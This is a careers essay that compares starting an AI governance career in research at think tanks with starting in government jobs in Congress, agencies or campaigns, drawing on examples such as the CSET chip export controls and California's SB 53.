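# Research Training or Policy Work First: How Newcomers to AI Governance Should Start

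## What newcomers do in research jobs and in government jobs

AI governance is the work of creating rules, policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI, and putting them into practice. It includes laws such as California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks. It also includes export controls on advanced chips, technical standards, and government tests of new AI systems. People do this work in legislatures, agencies, companies, universities and think tanks (organisations outside government that research policy questions to influence policy).

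No single training leads into the field, and people in it disagree about the best first job. Some advise starting with supervised research at a think tank or academic centre, while others advise starting with a job in a legislature, an agency or a campaign. Many recommend moving between research and government over a career, with the first job as only one step. Most of the published advice is American, and much of it comes from people with a stake in one route.

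A graduate in Washington might choose between a research assistant post at a think tank and a junior post in the office of a member of the House of Representatives. The job descriptions suggest that a year in either job would consist largely of office work.

### The places that hire

Some think tanks resemble universities without students, some depend on government research contracts, and some exist mainly to promote an agenda. Academic centres are research groups inside universities. According to Tufts University's careers guide, *Introduction to Working in Policy and Research*, they often fall somewhere between a think tank and a firm that evaluates programmes under contract, and they are often considerably smaller than either. The two categories can overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI policy, is a think tank inside Georgetown University.

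In Congress the main split is between personal offices and committees. A personal office serves one senator or representative, and its staff deal with whatever that member has to deal with, from a voter's trouble with a federal agency to a vote on chip exports. A committee covers a subject. It revises the bills in its area and decides which ones go forward, so its staff often have more direct sway over policy, as 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* explains. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice nonprofit that wants more people working on AI risk, and it revised this guide in 2026.)

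Agencies carry out what Congress and the president decide. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, specifies which chips American firms may sell abroad and to whom. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what AI systems can do. Election campaigns need policy staff too. According to Tufts University's guide, even most campaigns for mayor or city council will probably have a policy team.

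A fellowship can place someone in a government office while an outside organisation pays their salary. Horizon, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science all run such programmes in Congress. These usually last about a year, and most are meant for people with an advanced degree or several years of work experience, so they suit career changers better than new graduates. The states have similar schemes. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a placement of about a year in California's Department of Technology, paying $90,000 to $110,000, for a mid-career AI expert to advise on frontier AI safety and contribute to reports for the legislature.

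### The first year

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Research Associate, U.S. Foreign Policy*, a 2026 job advertisement from one of the country's largest foreign policy think tanks, is a good example of what think tanks offer newcomers. It lists eight duties, only one of which is to conduct research, on topics such as technology and geopolitics or competition with China. The associate also keeps the senior fellow's schedule, arranges travel, handles correspondence, prepares budgets and expense vouchers, organises events, helps edit reports and assists with social media. The advertisement doesn't specify how much time each duty takes, and a generous fellow may hand over a lot of research, but the list gives applicants no reason to expect to spend most days on research.

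Other posts come closer to what applicants picture. In *Research Assistant, Technology Policy* (2025), the American Enterprise Institute sought someone to collaborate with its technology policy scholars. Tufts University distinguishes research associates, who produce original research and work with senior colleagues on reports, from special assistants, who do administrative work and some research. Graduates who can use a statistical package have a better chance of becoming research associates. Many of the others spend a few years as assistants and then try to become associates, and whether they succeed depends on the organisation's culture.

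The congressional offer would probably be for a job as a staff assistant or legislative correspondent. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) covers 188 advertisements for staff assistants, most of them in the House, from roughly the past decade. The usual duties seem to involve little analysis: sorting mail, greeting visitors, answering phones, keeping track of office supplies, arranging tours and running the internship programme. Some staff assistants also drive the member to events.

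A legislative correspondent works closer to policy. According to the Senate Employment Office's *position descriptions*, the correspondent sorts letters from voters, researches the issues they raise and drafts replies. He or she also helps senior staff track bills and prepare for hearings, and meets with groups of constituents. The letters probably become dull within a few months, but each one requires the writer to find out the senator's position and put it in words the office will sign, which takes some political judgment.

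Many people start below the entry-level staff jobs, as interns. 80,000 Hours warns that a congressional intern will probably spend much of the time answering phones and will not get to specialise in AI. Internships still matter because there are now fewer entry-level staff jobs. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Omar Awan used House pay records to count staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides. The total fell by roughly 16 percent, from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Over 5,750 interns worked in House members' offices in 2025. Since 2009, only 13 percent of interns have stayed or come back, though many presumably never meant to. Awan founded HillClimbers, the firm that compiles these data, and was previously director of strategy for the House's chief administrative officer.

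Committee jobs involve more policy work but are harder to get straight from university. A Senate committee's most junior staff answer phones, file records, help set up hearings and proofread transcripts. The Senate Employment Office describes the next job up as one for candidates with a year or two of policy experience, who do background research, prepare oversight letters and briefing materials for hearings, and help draft bills and amendments.

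Agency work varies so much that an applicant has to look at the particular office. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of staff who design research programmes, scientists who run experiments and officials who manage defence contracts worth millions. Hiring often takes months, and citizenship rules close many of these posts to foreigners. Policy work on a campaign ends on election day or soon after, whatever the result.

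### Pay, hours and length of stay

The Council on Foreign Relations offered $55,000 to $58,000 for one post in 2026 and asked for a bachelor's degree plus at least a year of related work or internships. It gave the same range for a New York post, *Research Associate, Geoeconomics*. The Brookings Institution projected a salary of $54,000 for its *Research Assistant* post (2024). Both institutions are large and established, and small think tanks may pay less.

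Congress's reputation for paying junior staff badly, which 80,000 Hours repeats, looks somewhat out of date given recent figures. In the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026), the median staff assistant received $60,007 in 2025 ($61,643 in 2026 dollars), about a third more than in 2016 after inflation. The median legislative correspondent received $62,921 in 2026 dollars. A staff assistant on a House committee received $69,910, also in 2026 dollars, according to a companion report from the service.

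Our graduate is unlikely to start at the median, though. The sample for members' offices includes only people who held the same title in the same office for a whole calendar year, so it leaves out anyone hired during the year. It also combines staff in Washington with staff in the members' home districts, and counts bonuses and overtime as well as salary. The House sets a minimum salary of $45,000. A new hire could be offered anything from that to the low $60,000s, so it is fair to conclude that the two jobs pay about the same.

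Research jobs and government jobs have different hours. Tufts University says ordinary policy jobs run from about nine to six, with some late nights before a big report, though campaigns are an exception. 80,000 Hours says congressional staff commonly work 60 hours or more a week when Congress is in session, and work can run late into the night. A think tank therefore probably pays better per hour, at least in those weeks.

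Congress has looser entry requirements than think tanks. Offices hiring staff assistants typically want some college or a bachelor's degree, and they prefer applicants with a Capitol Hill internship and ties to the member's state or district. The Senate Employment Office says these hires usually have zero to two years of experience. Think tanks hire people with bachelor's degrees for junior jobs, but Syracuse University's *Think Tanks Field Guide* lists a master's or doctorate as the qualification for substantive research posts. Junior think tank staff commonly leave after two or three years.

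How long people stay in the congressional posts is less clear. An older Congressional Research Service study, covering 2006 to 2016, found a median of 0.9 years in post for House staff assistants and 0.8 for legislative correspondents. These figures can't be compared directly with the two or three years at a think tank, because the study measured each March how long people had served so far, which is shorter than the time they would eventually serve. It also restarted the count whenever someone changed title, so the short medians could reflect quick promotions as easily as quick exits.

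### Kinds of work and kinds of skill

"Research" and "government" are rather crude labels for this work. Miles Brundage (2024), who then managed a policy research team at OpenAI and had earlier worked at the US Department of Energy, divides AI policy work into research, implementation and engagement. Research means working out what a policy should be; his example is an academic who studies how to design international institutions for governing AI. Implementation means putting a policy into effect. Engagement means dealing with people who have an interest in the policy, for example by managing a company's relations with a particular outside group. He adds that many jobs combine them. A "trust and safety" team at an AI company, which polices how customers use the company's products, might do a lot of implementation with some research and some engagement.

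The graduate's two offers don't fit neatly into his division. The associate at the Council on Foreign Relations does some research and a fair amount of engagement, through events and social media. The legislative correspondent engages with voters and does a little research. Neither does much implementation, because think tanks have no legal powers and Congress leaves agencies to carry out its laws. So neither job directly teaches how a rule on AI gets enforced. The slogan "practice first" lumps together writing laws, running programmes and winning elections, which are different kinds of practice.

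Analytical skill is the ability to break down a policy question, weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion that withstands criticism. Political skill is the ability to see who decides, what they can accept and how to get a proposal adopted and carried out. Arnold Meltsner, in his 1976 book *Policy Analysts in the Bureaucracy*, treated these as separate scales, so a person could be high on both, low on both, or high on only one.

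Meltsner studied policy analysts inside the US government when the profession was fairly new. It emerged in Washington in the late 1960s, according to the book description from Ingram Academic. He called analysts with high analytical and low political skill technicians, those with the opposite profile politicians, those strong on both entrepreneurs, and those weak on both pretenders. *The Skills of Policy Analysis?* uses Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who tried to put policymaking on a rational basis, as its model of a technician. A technician can write an excellent memo on licensing AI developers without knowing which committee would block the idea, while a politician knows the committee but may not notice that the licensing scheme would not work.

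Meltsner found that the technical role was the most common, but his typology is fifty years old. *Policy analysts in the bureaucracy revisited* (2011) reports that more recent studies found little evidence that technicians predominate among analysts in public agencies. The two scales are still useful because they allow for jobs that build both skills or neither. A year spent booking flights or arranging Capitol tours, for example, could do very little for either skill.

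Job titles are a poor guide to what a newcomer will do. After coding well over a thousand congressional job advertisements, the Congressional Research Service warned that offices give different titles to much the same work and bundle different work under the same title. Judging by the duties, a research assistant on a Senate committee may well do more research than a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations. The title "fellow" is even less informative. Some congressional offices use it for unpaid interns. At the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with offices in London and Washington, a research fellow supervises junior researchers and earns £84,000 to £103,500 in London, according to a July 2026 notice on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The Council on Foreign Relations has a ten-month fellowship for technologists that pays $136,500, also advertised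 through Effective Altruism. A graduate comparing offers would learn more by asking what the last person in the post did on a typical day.

### Entry in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The two routes look more alike to applicants in Britain, where some think tanks advertise on Working for an MP, a website for jobs with members of Parliament. Resolution Foundation's *Final Think Tank Ops Network 2024 Recruitment Info* (2024) directs applicants to the site. Careers advisers at the University of Oxford say that think tanks' own websites are the most common source of vacancies, and that it is worth writing to a think tank even when it isn't advertising a job.

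The larger difference is in government jobs. Most British policy officials are permanent civil servants who stay when the governing party changes, and graduates compete for these posts through open recruitment, including the Fast Stream scheme. Some British government jobs are research jobs. For example, the AI Security Institute, a government body in London, has recruited research assistants. In Brussels, a common first step is a traineeship of about five months at the European Commission or the European Parliament. Permanent EU officials usually enter by competitive exam, while members of the European Parliament choose their own assistants, as members of Congress do.

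## The case for learning research first

Most people who advise starting in research expect the newcomer to move on after a few years, often into government. They reason that officials have little time to learn on the job, so it helps to arrive with some knowledge, and that analysis is hard to learn under deadline. They add that governments tend to need expertise too quickly for anyone to acquire it then, and that a junior think tank post shows a newcomer more of the policy world than most junior government posts do. Many of these advisers have worked at think tanks, and most base their advice on Washington.

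### Officials use what they already know

A former State Department official who had worked in policy planning recalled realising that people stopped learning once they entered government. For as long as they stayed, they relied on the knowledge they had brought with them. Policy planning is supposed to think about the long run, so its staff should have had more time to learn than anyone else in the department.

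The best-known version of the idea is Henry Kissinger's. He was a Harvard professor before he became national security adviser and then secretary of state. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), he wrote that "a period in high office consumes intellectual capital; it does not create it" (reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Almanac Henry Kissinger on the illusion of growing into an office*, 2015). He thought that cabinet members, too busy running their departments, learn how to make decisions but not what decisions to make, and that most leave with the insights they came in with. In the book's third chapter, he explains that leaders have little time to reflect because urgent business keeps crowding out important business (quoted in WIST, an online collection of quotations, 2015).

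Suppose a senator's aide has two days to advise on a bill restricting exports of AI chips. That is enough time to learn what the sponsors want and who opposes them, but probably not how a chip factory works or which machines China can't build for itself. On those questions, she will rely on what she already knows or on somebody else's view.

As advice about a first job, though, Kissinger's argument is weaker than it looks. He was writing about cabinet members, and a 23-year-old staff assistant has very little intellectual capital to consume. Kissinger also grants that office teaches decision-making, which is a large part of what a policy career requires. And his argument shows only that people should know their subject before they hold a senior post, which may be fifteen years away. Someone could start in Congress, spend their early thirties at a think tank and reach high office just as well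 prepared.

Another objection is that officials don't need to be experts because they can find experts to consult. Todd Moss, a former deputy assistant secretary of state who now runs a think tank on energy poverty, makes this argument in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*. He works a lot on nuclear power and knows nothing about nuclear engineering, but he has a network of people who understand it. He thinks someone who arrives as the world's expert on a subject is unlikely to change policy, because they lack the surrounding context and won't count a messy compromise as success.

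I find this reply only partly convincing, because an official who relies on other people's expertise still has to decide which experts to rely on. Moss himself wants people to have a baseline in their field.

In the debate over chip controls, for example, Nvidia's chief executive said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips to China, while Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). An official who knew nothing about the trade would have had trouble telling which of them to believe.

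A researcher's sense of what the best models can do also becomes outdated within months. Knowledge of export law, or of how regulators inspect a dangerous industry, stays useful much longer, so a newcomer who wants to build knowledge for later would do better to use a research job to study subjects like these.

### Learning to take a question apart

In 2023, people hiring for AI governance research organisations, among them the Centre for the Governance of AI and the nonprofit Rethink Priorities, described what they wanted in a researcher:

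- deep knowledge of one or two subjects, such as AI hardware or the Chinese AI industry, and the ability to get up to speed quickly on another
- comfort with probability, statistics and expected value, though not necessarily a science degree
- a habit of looking for the best arguments on both sides, and of showing readers how a conclusion was reached
- a sense of how much weight a regression, a historical trend or an expert's opinion will bear, and of when a simplification leaves out something important
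- rigour, clear writing and an interest in whether the work will change anything

Policy development means turning a broad aim into a concrete proposal that a specific institution could adopt. For this work, they also wanted knowledge of how AI systems work and could cause harm, familiarity with how the institution operates in practice, and the ability to judge whether a policy would do more good than harm.

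A few people, speaking only about their own teams, said that junior researchers were often weak at writing and at breaking down complex questions. They also said newcomers put too much effort into learning who is doing what in the field, which is easy to pick up, and too little into learning facts such as what powers an agency has or how the United States regulated cybersecurity. This is a small sample, but the complaints are specific enough to be useful.

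A beginner who is asked whether a government should require a licence for large training runs (the long computations that produce the most powerful models) will probably list points for and against. Breaking the question down means finding the smaller questions that the answer depends on.

One question is what harm the licence should prevent. A check before release might be enough to stop criminals from misusing a finished model, but it comes too late to stop spies from stealing the model or to prevent damage while the company is still testing it.

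Another question is what counts as a large training run. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching the threshold takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or nearly three million chip-days. A company with 25,000 of these chips would need almost four months, and a company with 100,000 would need about a month. A licence requirement set at that threshold would therefore apply only to rich companies at first. It would apply to more of them as they bought more chips, but better training methods would let other developers build equally capable models while staying below the threshold. The researcher has to decide whether computation is a good enough sign of danger, and who should change the threshold when it no longer is.

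The researcher would also have to consider who would run the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports, but licensing how American companies use chips at home would probably require a new law. The agency would need grounds for refusing an application and staff who could assess one. The researcher would then have to ask who gains while applicants wait, and whether a weaker measure, such as making companies report large runs, would achieve most of the benefit. Someone who has worked through these questions could say what evidence would change their mind, whether they ended up for or against licensing.

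Doing this well takes weeks, which a legislative correspondent with a pile of letters to answer doesn't have. It also takes somebody to point out that the draft assumes, without arguing for it, that more computation means more danger. Shaikh (2025), in *Career Advice for Policy Researchers*, reports a huge difference in writing quality between papers that one or two polite reviewers have read and papers that three or more experts have gone through line by line. Shaikh, a defence analyst at the research organisation RAND, has seen many drafts as an editor for several think tanks.

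A junior post may not supply this kind of attention. Shaikh also says that think tank leaders are often so busy networking and fundraising that they give their staff too little feedback, and that many junior think tankers spend part of their time planning events. At some think tanks, assistants mostly ghostwrite for senior scholars, so they leave without published work under their own names. A newcomer might learn less about analysis in the Council on Foreign Relations post, where only one of the eight duties is research, than in a good committee job. The argument works for posts with real supervision, so applicants should ask who reads the drafts and how often.

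Newcomers can test whether research suits them before they take any job. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* suggests writing analyses of AI policy questions, posting them on a blog and asking people whose judgment the writer respects for comments. If about a month of this brings neither encouragement nor much progress, the guide advises against spending much more time working alone. Many researchers need mentors and colleagues, and a fellowship or graduate programme may suit them better.

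### CSET and the chip controls

People who favour research first often point to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its researchers began working on AI policy in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about the technology. They studied export controls, data protection and cybersecurity, and according to 80,000 Hours, they were ready when AI progress sped up and the government needed expertise.

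Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored CSET reports that urged the United States and its allies to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In September 2020 Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, recommended multilateral controls on the equipment to the House Budget Committee. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, in the National Security Council and the White House science office. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that they were told as early as the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment.

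The plan grew to cover AI chips too. It relied on the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government control goods made abroad with American technology. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and the Commerce Department published them on October 7 of that year. Chhabra won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra knew exactly what he was doing from the day he arrived. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* notes that he became the National Security Council's coordinator for technology and later went to Anthropic.

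Much of this would probably have happened without CSET. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese firm Huawei in 2019, used the foreign direct product rule against it in 2020, and pressed the Netherlands to hold back its most advanced chipmaking machines. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body set up by Congress, recommended export controls in a 750-page report in 2021. The commission's research lead, Chris McGuire, also joined the Biden administration, and he credits the Trump administration with showing that the legal tools existed. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan. Events also helped. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 made officials feel they had to move quickly.

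*China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the large Washington security think tank CSIS, reports that China's leaders had also come to see harsher American measures as inevitable, including some of those in the October rules. But the timing, breadth and sophistication of the controls surprised them. This fits other accounts. *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (Swanson 2022) contrasts the new rules with a Trump approach that people saw as aggressive but scattershot. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia 2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, concludes that the administration built on earlier efforts and made them more systematic. I think some tougher controls were coming anyway, and that prepared researchers made them broader and more coherent.

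 Even that credit is hard to divide between the research and the political skill of the people who carried it into the White House.

The preparation didn't prevent mistakes. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing modified chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which Commerce banned a year later. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the controls were meant to allow. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the manufacturer had used older equipment and a technique already familiar from Taiwan. According to the same analysis, the Commerce Department came to recognise that it had relied too heavily on the specifications of individual chips. Lobbying by equipment makers may account for some of the gaps, so it would be unfair to blame the researchers for all of them.

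The influence didn't last, either. In August 2025 the second Trump administration reversed a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. People also still disagree about whether the controls were good policy. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that they can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

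The example's main weakness as a guide for newcomers is that Matheny and Chhabra had government experience before they did the research. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, before he founded CSET, and Chhabra had worked on the National Security Council staff under President Obama. So although the case is good evidence that a period of research can prepare people for senior posts, it is rather weak evidence that research should come first. Junior staff did benefit from working at CSET. It lists an interview that one of its research analysts gave on protecting the chip supply chain after Washington restricted sales by Nvidia and AMD, and a junior congressional aide would seldom get to speak publicly on such a subject.

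CSET is also an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded. Several experts have warned 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear, and even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a given piece of research made a difference or whether the policy was any good. Moss, who has spent most of his career trying to influence the US government from outside, calls the failure rate huge and compares the work to venture capital. An older 80,000 Hours guide, *Think tank research*, found that studies of think tanks' influence were non-committal, although political insiders told 80,000 Hours that think tanks were an important source of ideas.

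Whether research gets used matters less in a first job than over a career. A paper on licensing that no government uses can still teach its author to analyse a policy, provided somebody competent explains what is wrong with it. A newcomer whose work gets neither readers nor criticism gains much less from the year.

### A way into government

A junior government job can be narrow. Someone who answers a senator's mail learns how one office works, while a think tank assistant may deal with congressional staff, agency officials, companies and journalists in the same month, even if only to invite them to an event. Moss says outsiders often hear what is happening across agencies before insiders do. He also says that people he first knew as congressional interns now hold very influential positions, which suggests that the benefits of time spent around government come slowly.

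The other attraction of a think tank job is the senior people a newcomer works for. They often move into government when their party wins, and they sometimes take trusted juniors with them or recommend them to others. More than 60 percent of assistant secretaries at the State Department early in the Obama administration came from think tanks, and by January 2018 at least 66 current and former employees of the conservative Heritage Foundation had joined the first Trump administration.

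These figures are weak evidence of a research assistant's chances, however, because they cover people who got senior jobs, many after long careers, and leave out the assistants who applied unsuccessfully. Measuring how well the route works would require following everyone who started on it.

The route also depends on American conditions more than its advocates tend to mention. 80,000 Hours says US think tanks are particularly influential partly because staff move between them and the executive branch, and partly because members of Congress have relatively more freedom and civil service jobs have less prestige. Britain has a permanent civil service, so a change of government opens far fewer posts to think tank staff. A British graduate who wants to work in a ministry therefore has less reason to work at a think tank first.

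### The shortage of jobs in the middle

In theory, a think tank researcher starts by assisting a senior scholar, then leads projects, then directs a programme. Moving from assistant to project leader is the hard step, because small programmes depend on project grants and often can't reliably pay for anyone between the director and the assistants. Directors' jobs almost always go to people with substantial government or policy experience. Syracuse University notes that senior research posts usually require a doctorate or extensive specialised expertise. This requirement helps explain why juniors leave so soon.

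So someone who wants to be a researcher for life will usually have to leave and come back. This is less of a problem for someone who wants to work in government, since they may have planned to stay only about two or three years. Jobs in communications and operations tend to have clearer promotion paths but teach less analysis.

Getting in is also difficult. In April 2024 Brundage thought the field had too few senior researchers who could work independently and mentor others, and too many junior ones who needed a fair amount of supervision. By "too many" he meant that each job had a lot of applicants, and he still thought the world needed a bigger AI policy field. He said his impression of the job market was anecdotal and that he was not very familiar with the data. He attributed the shortage of senior people to the field being young, since experience takes time to gain, and to new think tanks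 competing to hire those who existed.

If he was right, the surplus weakens the case for research first, because the best reason to take a junior research job is the supervision, and the people who could provide it are in short supply. When a think tank hires four assistants for one overworked scholar, the assistants don't get much training.

Brundage hoped that government hiring would open up more junior posts. But in September 2025 The Wire China reported an exodus of specialist staff from the Commerce Department's export control work and described the National Security Council as gutted. Some of those who left may have taken senior jobs outside government. That would ease the shortage of mentors, but it may also have made it harder for juniors to move up. Export controls are a small part of AI governance, and hiring elsewhere could be quite different.

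Brundage told applicants not to let this discourage them. Someone who can't get a junior research post can publish on AI policy on the side while working as an AI engineer, managing products in another industry or researching a different topic. He particularly recommended getting experience managing and mentoring people, because the field was short of it.

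## The case for starting in a legislature, agency or campaign

A research paper on AI doesn't change policy until an official acts on it. People who advise starting in government think that newcomers should learn early what leads officials to act, and that the best way to learn this is to work with them.

The most detailed version of this case is 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* (2026), which says that the bottleneck is usually implementation rather than good ideas, though it gives no figures to support this. The guide uses "implementation" more broadly than Brundage does, to include getting details right, handling disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up. An aide who fixes a faulty clause is therefore implementing policy. The guide also calls junior think tank posts, which are research jobs, particularly good preparation for Congress or the executive branch.

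### Knowledge that stays in the office

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and find hard to write down. Anyone can read in a textbook that a committee normally has to approve a bill before the full chamber votes. An aide may find out that the chair won't schedule the bill while a certain colleague objects, and that the colleague would drop the objection in return for a small change to another bill.

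Outsiders can easily look up which agency licenses chip exports, but they have more trouble seeing which offices get their way through persuasion, contacts or a reputation for being right. 80,000 Hours suggests congressional staff jobs as one way to learn how this informal influence combines with formal power. Staff hold much of that influence. *Should you be a Christian Congressional Staffer?* (Christians for Impact, 2024) quotes Senator Ted Kennedy, who died in 2009, as saying that staff do 95 percent of the detailed drafting and negotiating, though the figure was presumably a guess.

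Staff also learn what their own member can accept. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona on AI in 2023 and 2024. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), she describes drawing up a list of ideas for AI bills and getting Kelly's view on which to pursue. One became a bill requiring the Commerce Department to run a public campaign on what AI can and can't do, which Kelly and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced in July 2024. A House version followed in September, and the bill came back in May 2025, combined with another on AI education. A researcher reading the text might call it timid without knowing, as Wagstaff did, what else had been on the list, what Kelly thought of those ideas, and how much work it took to find a partner in the other party.

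### How contractors lost their protection in SB 53

The public record of a bill doesn't always show who changed it. Journalists tried to learn who had changed the whistleblower clause in California's SB 53 and couldn't. Any account of what the junior aides saw is inferred from how such offices work.

The story starts with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which grew partly out of a conversation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that draws on the bill's supporters. A woman worked out her pitch on the car ride to the office of Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. A few months later, she heard that he had been thinking hard about how he could help. The only record of a meeting like that may be an entry in a calendar, and a junior aide might well be the person who keeps that calendar.

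SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. After 165 companies and organisations opposed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 the group recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties. Researchers were better placed at this stage because people like them were writing the recommendations.

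Wiener had meanwhile got an earlier version of SB 53 through the state Senate. In July he amended it heavily, called the new text "a working draft" and asked for comments, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He also wrote to several AI companies for suggestions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as still covering contractors and proposes adding yearly outside audits from 2030. Outsiders could read all of this, but an aide who opened the senator's mail would probably also have known which companies had answered, what each wanted, and how seriously he took them.

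The bill then went before the Assembly's appropriations committee with about 260 others. The committee decides in secret which bills go forward. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the bill came out weaker on 29 August. By 5 September it had changed again, with dozens of insertions and deletions. The clause now covered only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, lost their protection. The new version also dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes before a hearing on 11 September and said they addressed opponents' concerns, but it didn't identify which opponent had asked for which change.

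The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out. Wiener's spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener couldn't recall the details, and his office later said it couldn't answer. A records request produced letters from companies and campaigners, but no direct communication with the senator or his staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the best explanation. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal trade secrets or damage the companies' reputations.

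An advocate who sponsors a bill can learn some of what its drafters know, as Gandhi did without working for the government. A junior aide may not have been in the room for the final bargaining, but could have compared successive drafts with the list of people who had just visited, which no researcher could do.

The history of the bill's casualty threshold is even less visible. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final text says more than 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had asked Wiener in a hearing where the figure of 100 came from. His spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." An outside analyst could spend a week looking for a risk model behind that threshold without learning this.

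Outsiders still have an advantage in interpreting the finished law. The newspaper concluded that it protects most reports only after somebody has been hurt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a wider rule. It covers an eligible employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. Neither condition requires harm to have already happened. When a reporter asked Wiener about this in November 2025, he sounded unsure. A careful lawyer reading the text would have been more useful here than someone who remembered the negotiations.

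In New York, the text of the RAISE Act was still open to change after both chambers had passed it. The bill was stricter than California's SB 53, which covers the same subject. Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out all of it and proposed wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The American Prospect explains that New York's governors can propose such edits before signing, but the legislature has to agree to them. City & State (2025) reported that, after a stalemate, the two sides settled on the California text with a handful of stronger terms. A researcher who spent that autumn analysing the bill as passed was studying a text that never took effect, while the sponsors' aides had good reason to treat it as a starting point for negotiation.

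### Legislatures

In January 2025, Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, joined the staff of Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico for a year. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, she says committee business took most of her time. The Senate Commerce Committee met almost every week to hold hearings or amend bills, and each meeting Luján planned to attend required a briefing memo that took two to five days to prepare. She and her colleagues researched the subject and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, and checked what Luján had said before. Then they condensed this into a few pages and wrote questions that he could ask and a witness could answer within five minutes.

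This is analytical work, though it leaves little room to explore questions freely. Other parts of the job involved bargaining. Nickelson drafted bills with offices of both parties, helped choose and prepare a witness when Luján was the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, and asked lobbyists technical questions that showed their company wasn't really trying to solve a problem.

One objection to starting this way is that the work is too broad to make anyone an expert on AI. Nickelson's team also covered broadband, social media and telecommunications. She rewrote hearing questions one morning because of a flood in New Mexico, and the theft of $400,000 worth of lobsters from a trucking company disrupted another day. Wagstaff handled NASA and aviation alongside AI. 80,000 Hours concedes that such "mile-wide" portfolios make it hard to focus on the issues one cares about most.

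Breadth helps with bargaining, because members trade support on one subject for support on another. It helps much less with judging whether a safety test works. Nickelson and Wagstaff could question companies closely because they had learned their science before they arrived in Congress, and Wagstaff had a doctorate and two decades of practice. Their accounts are good evidence that experts learn a lot in Congress, but weaker evidence that a 22-year-old with a bachelor's degree would.

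Less experienced people sometimes get AI work. Ella Genasci Smith, a master's student at Stanford, spent a summer in Senator John Hickenlooper's office with a portfolio that included AI and cybersecurity, as she describes in *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*. But she was a legislative fellow, and a regular intern would be lucky to get the same assignment.

State legislatures may suit a beginner better. 80,000 Hours says their jobs are less competitive and often bring responsibility sooner, and that one capable hire can make a big difference because state staffs are small and short of technical expertise. State legislatures also pass AI laws, while Wagstaff found almost no federal regulation of AI as of February 2026. The hours can be very long during sessions, particularly in Texas, which fits most of its lawmaking into five months every two years. Contacts in one state may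 be of little use elsewhere, and Congress could override much of the work.

### Agencies

A law usually sets an agency's goals and leaves many of the details to its staff. In the federal government, officials draft a rule, clear it with the White House if it is significant, publish it for comment, respond to the comments and issue a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. An official who has done this knows which objections from the agency's lawyers will stop a draft and how a vague phrase in a statute leads to months of argument.

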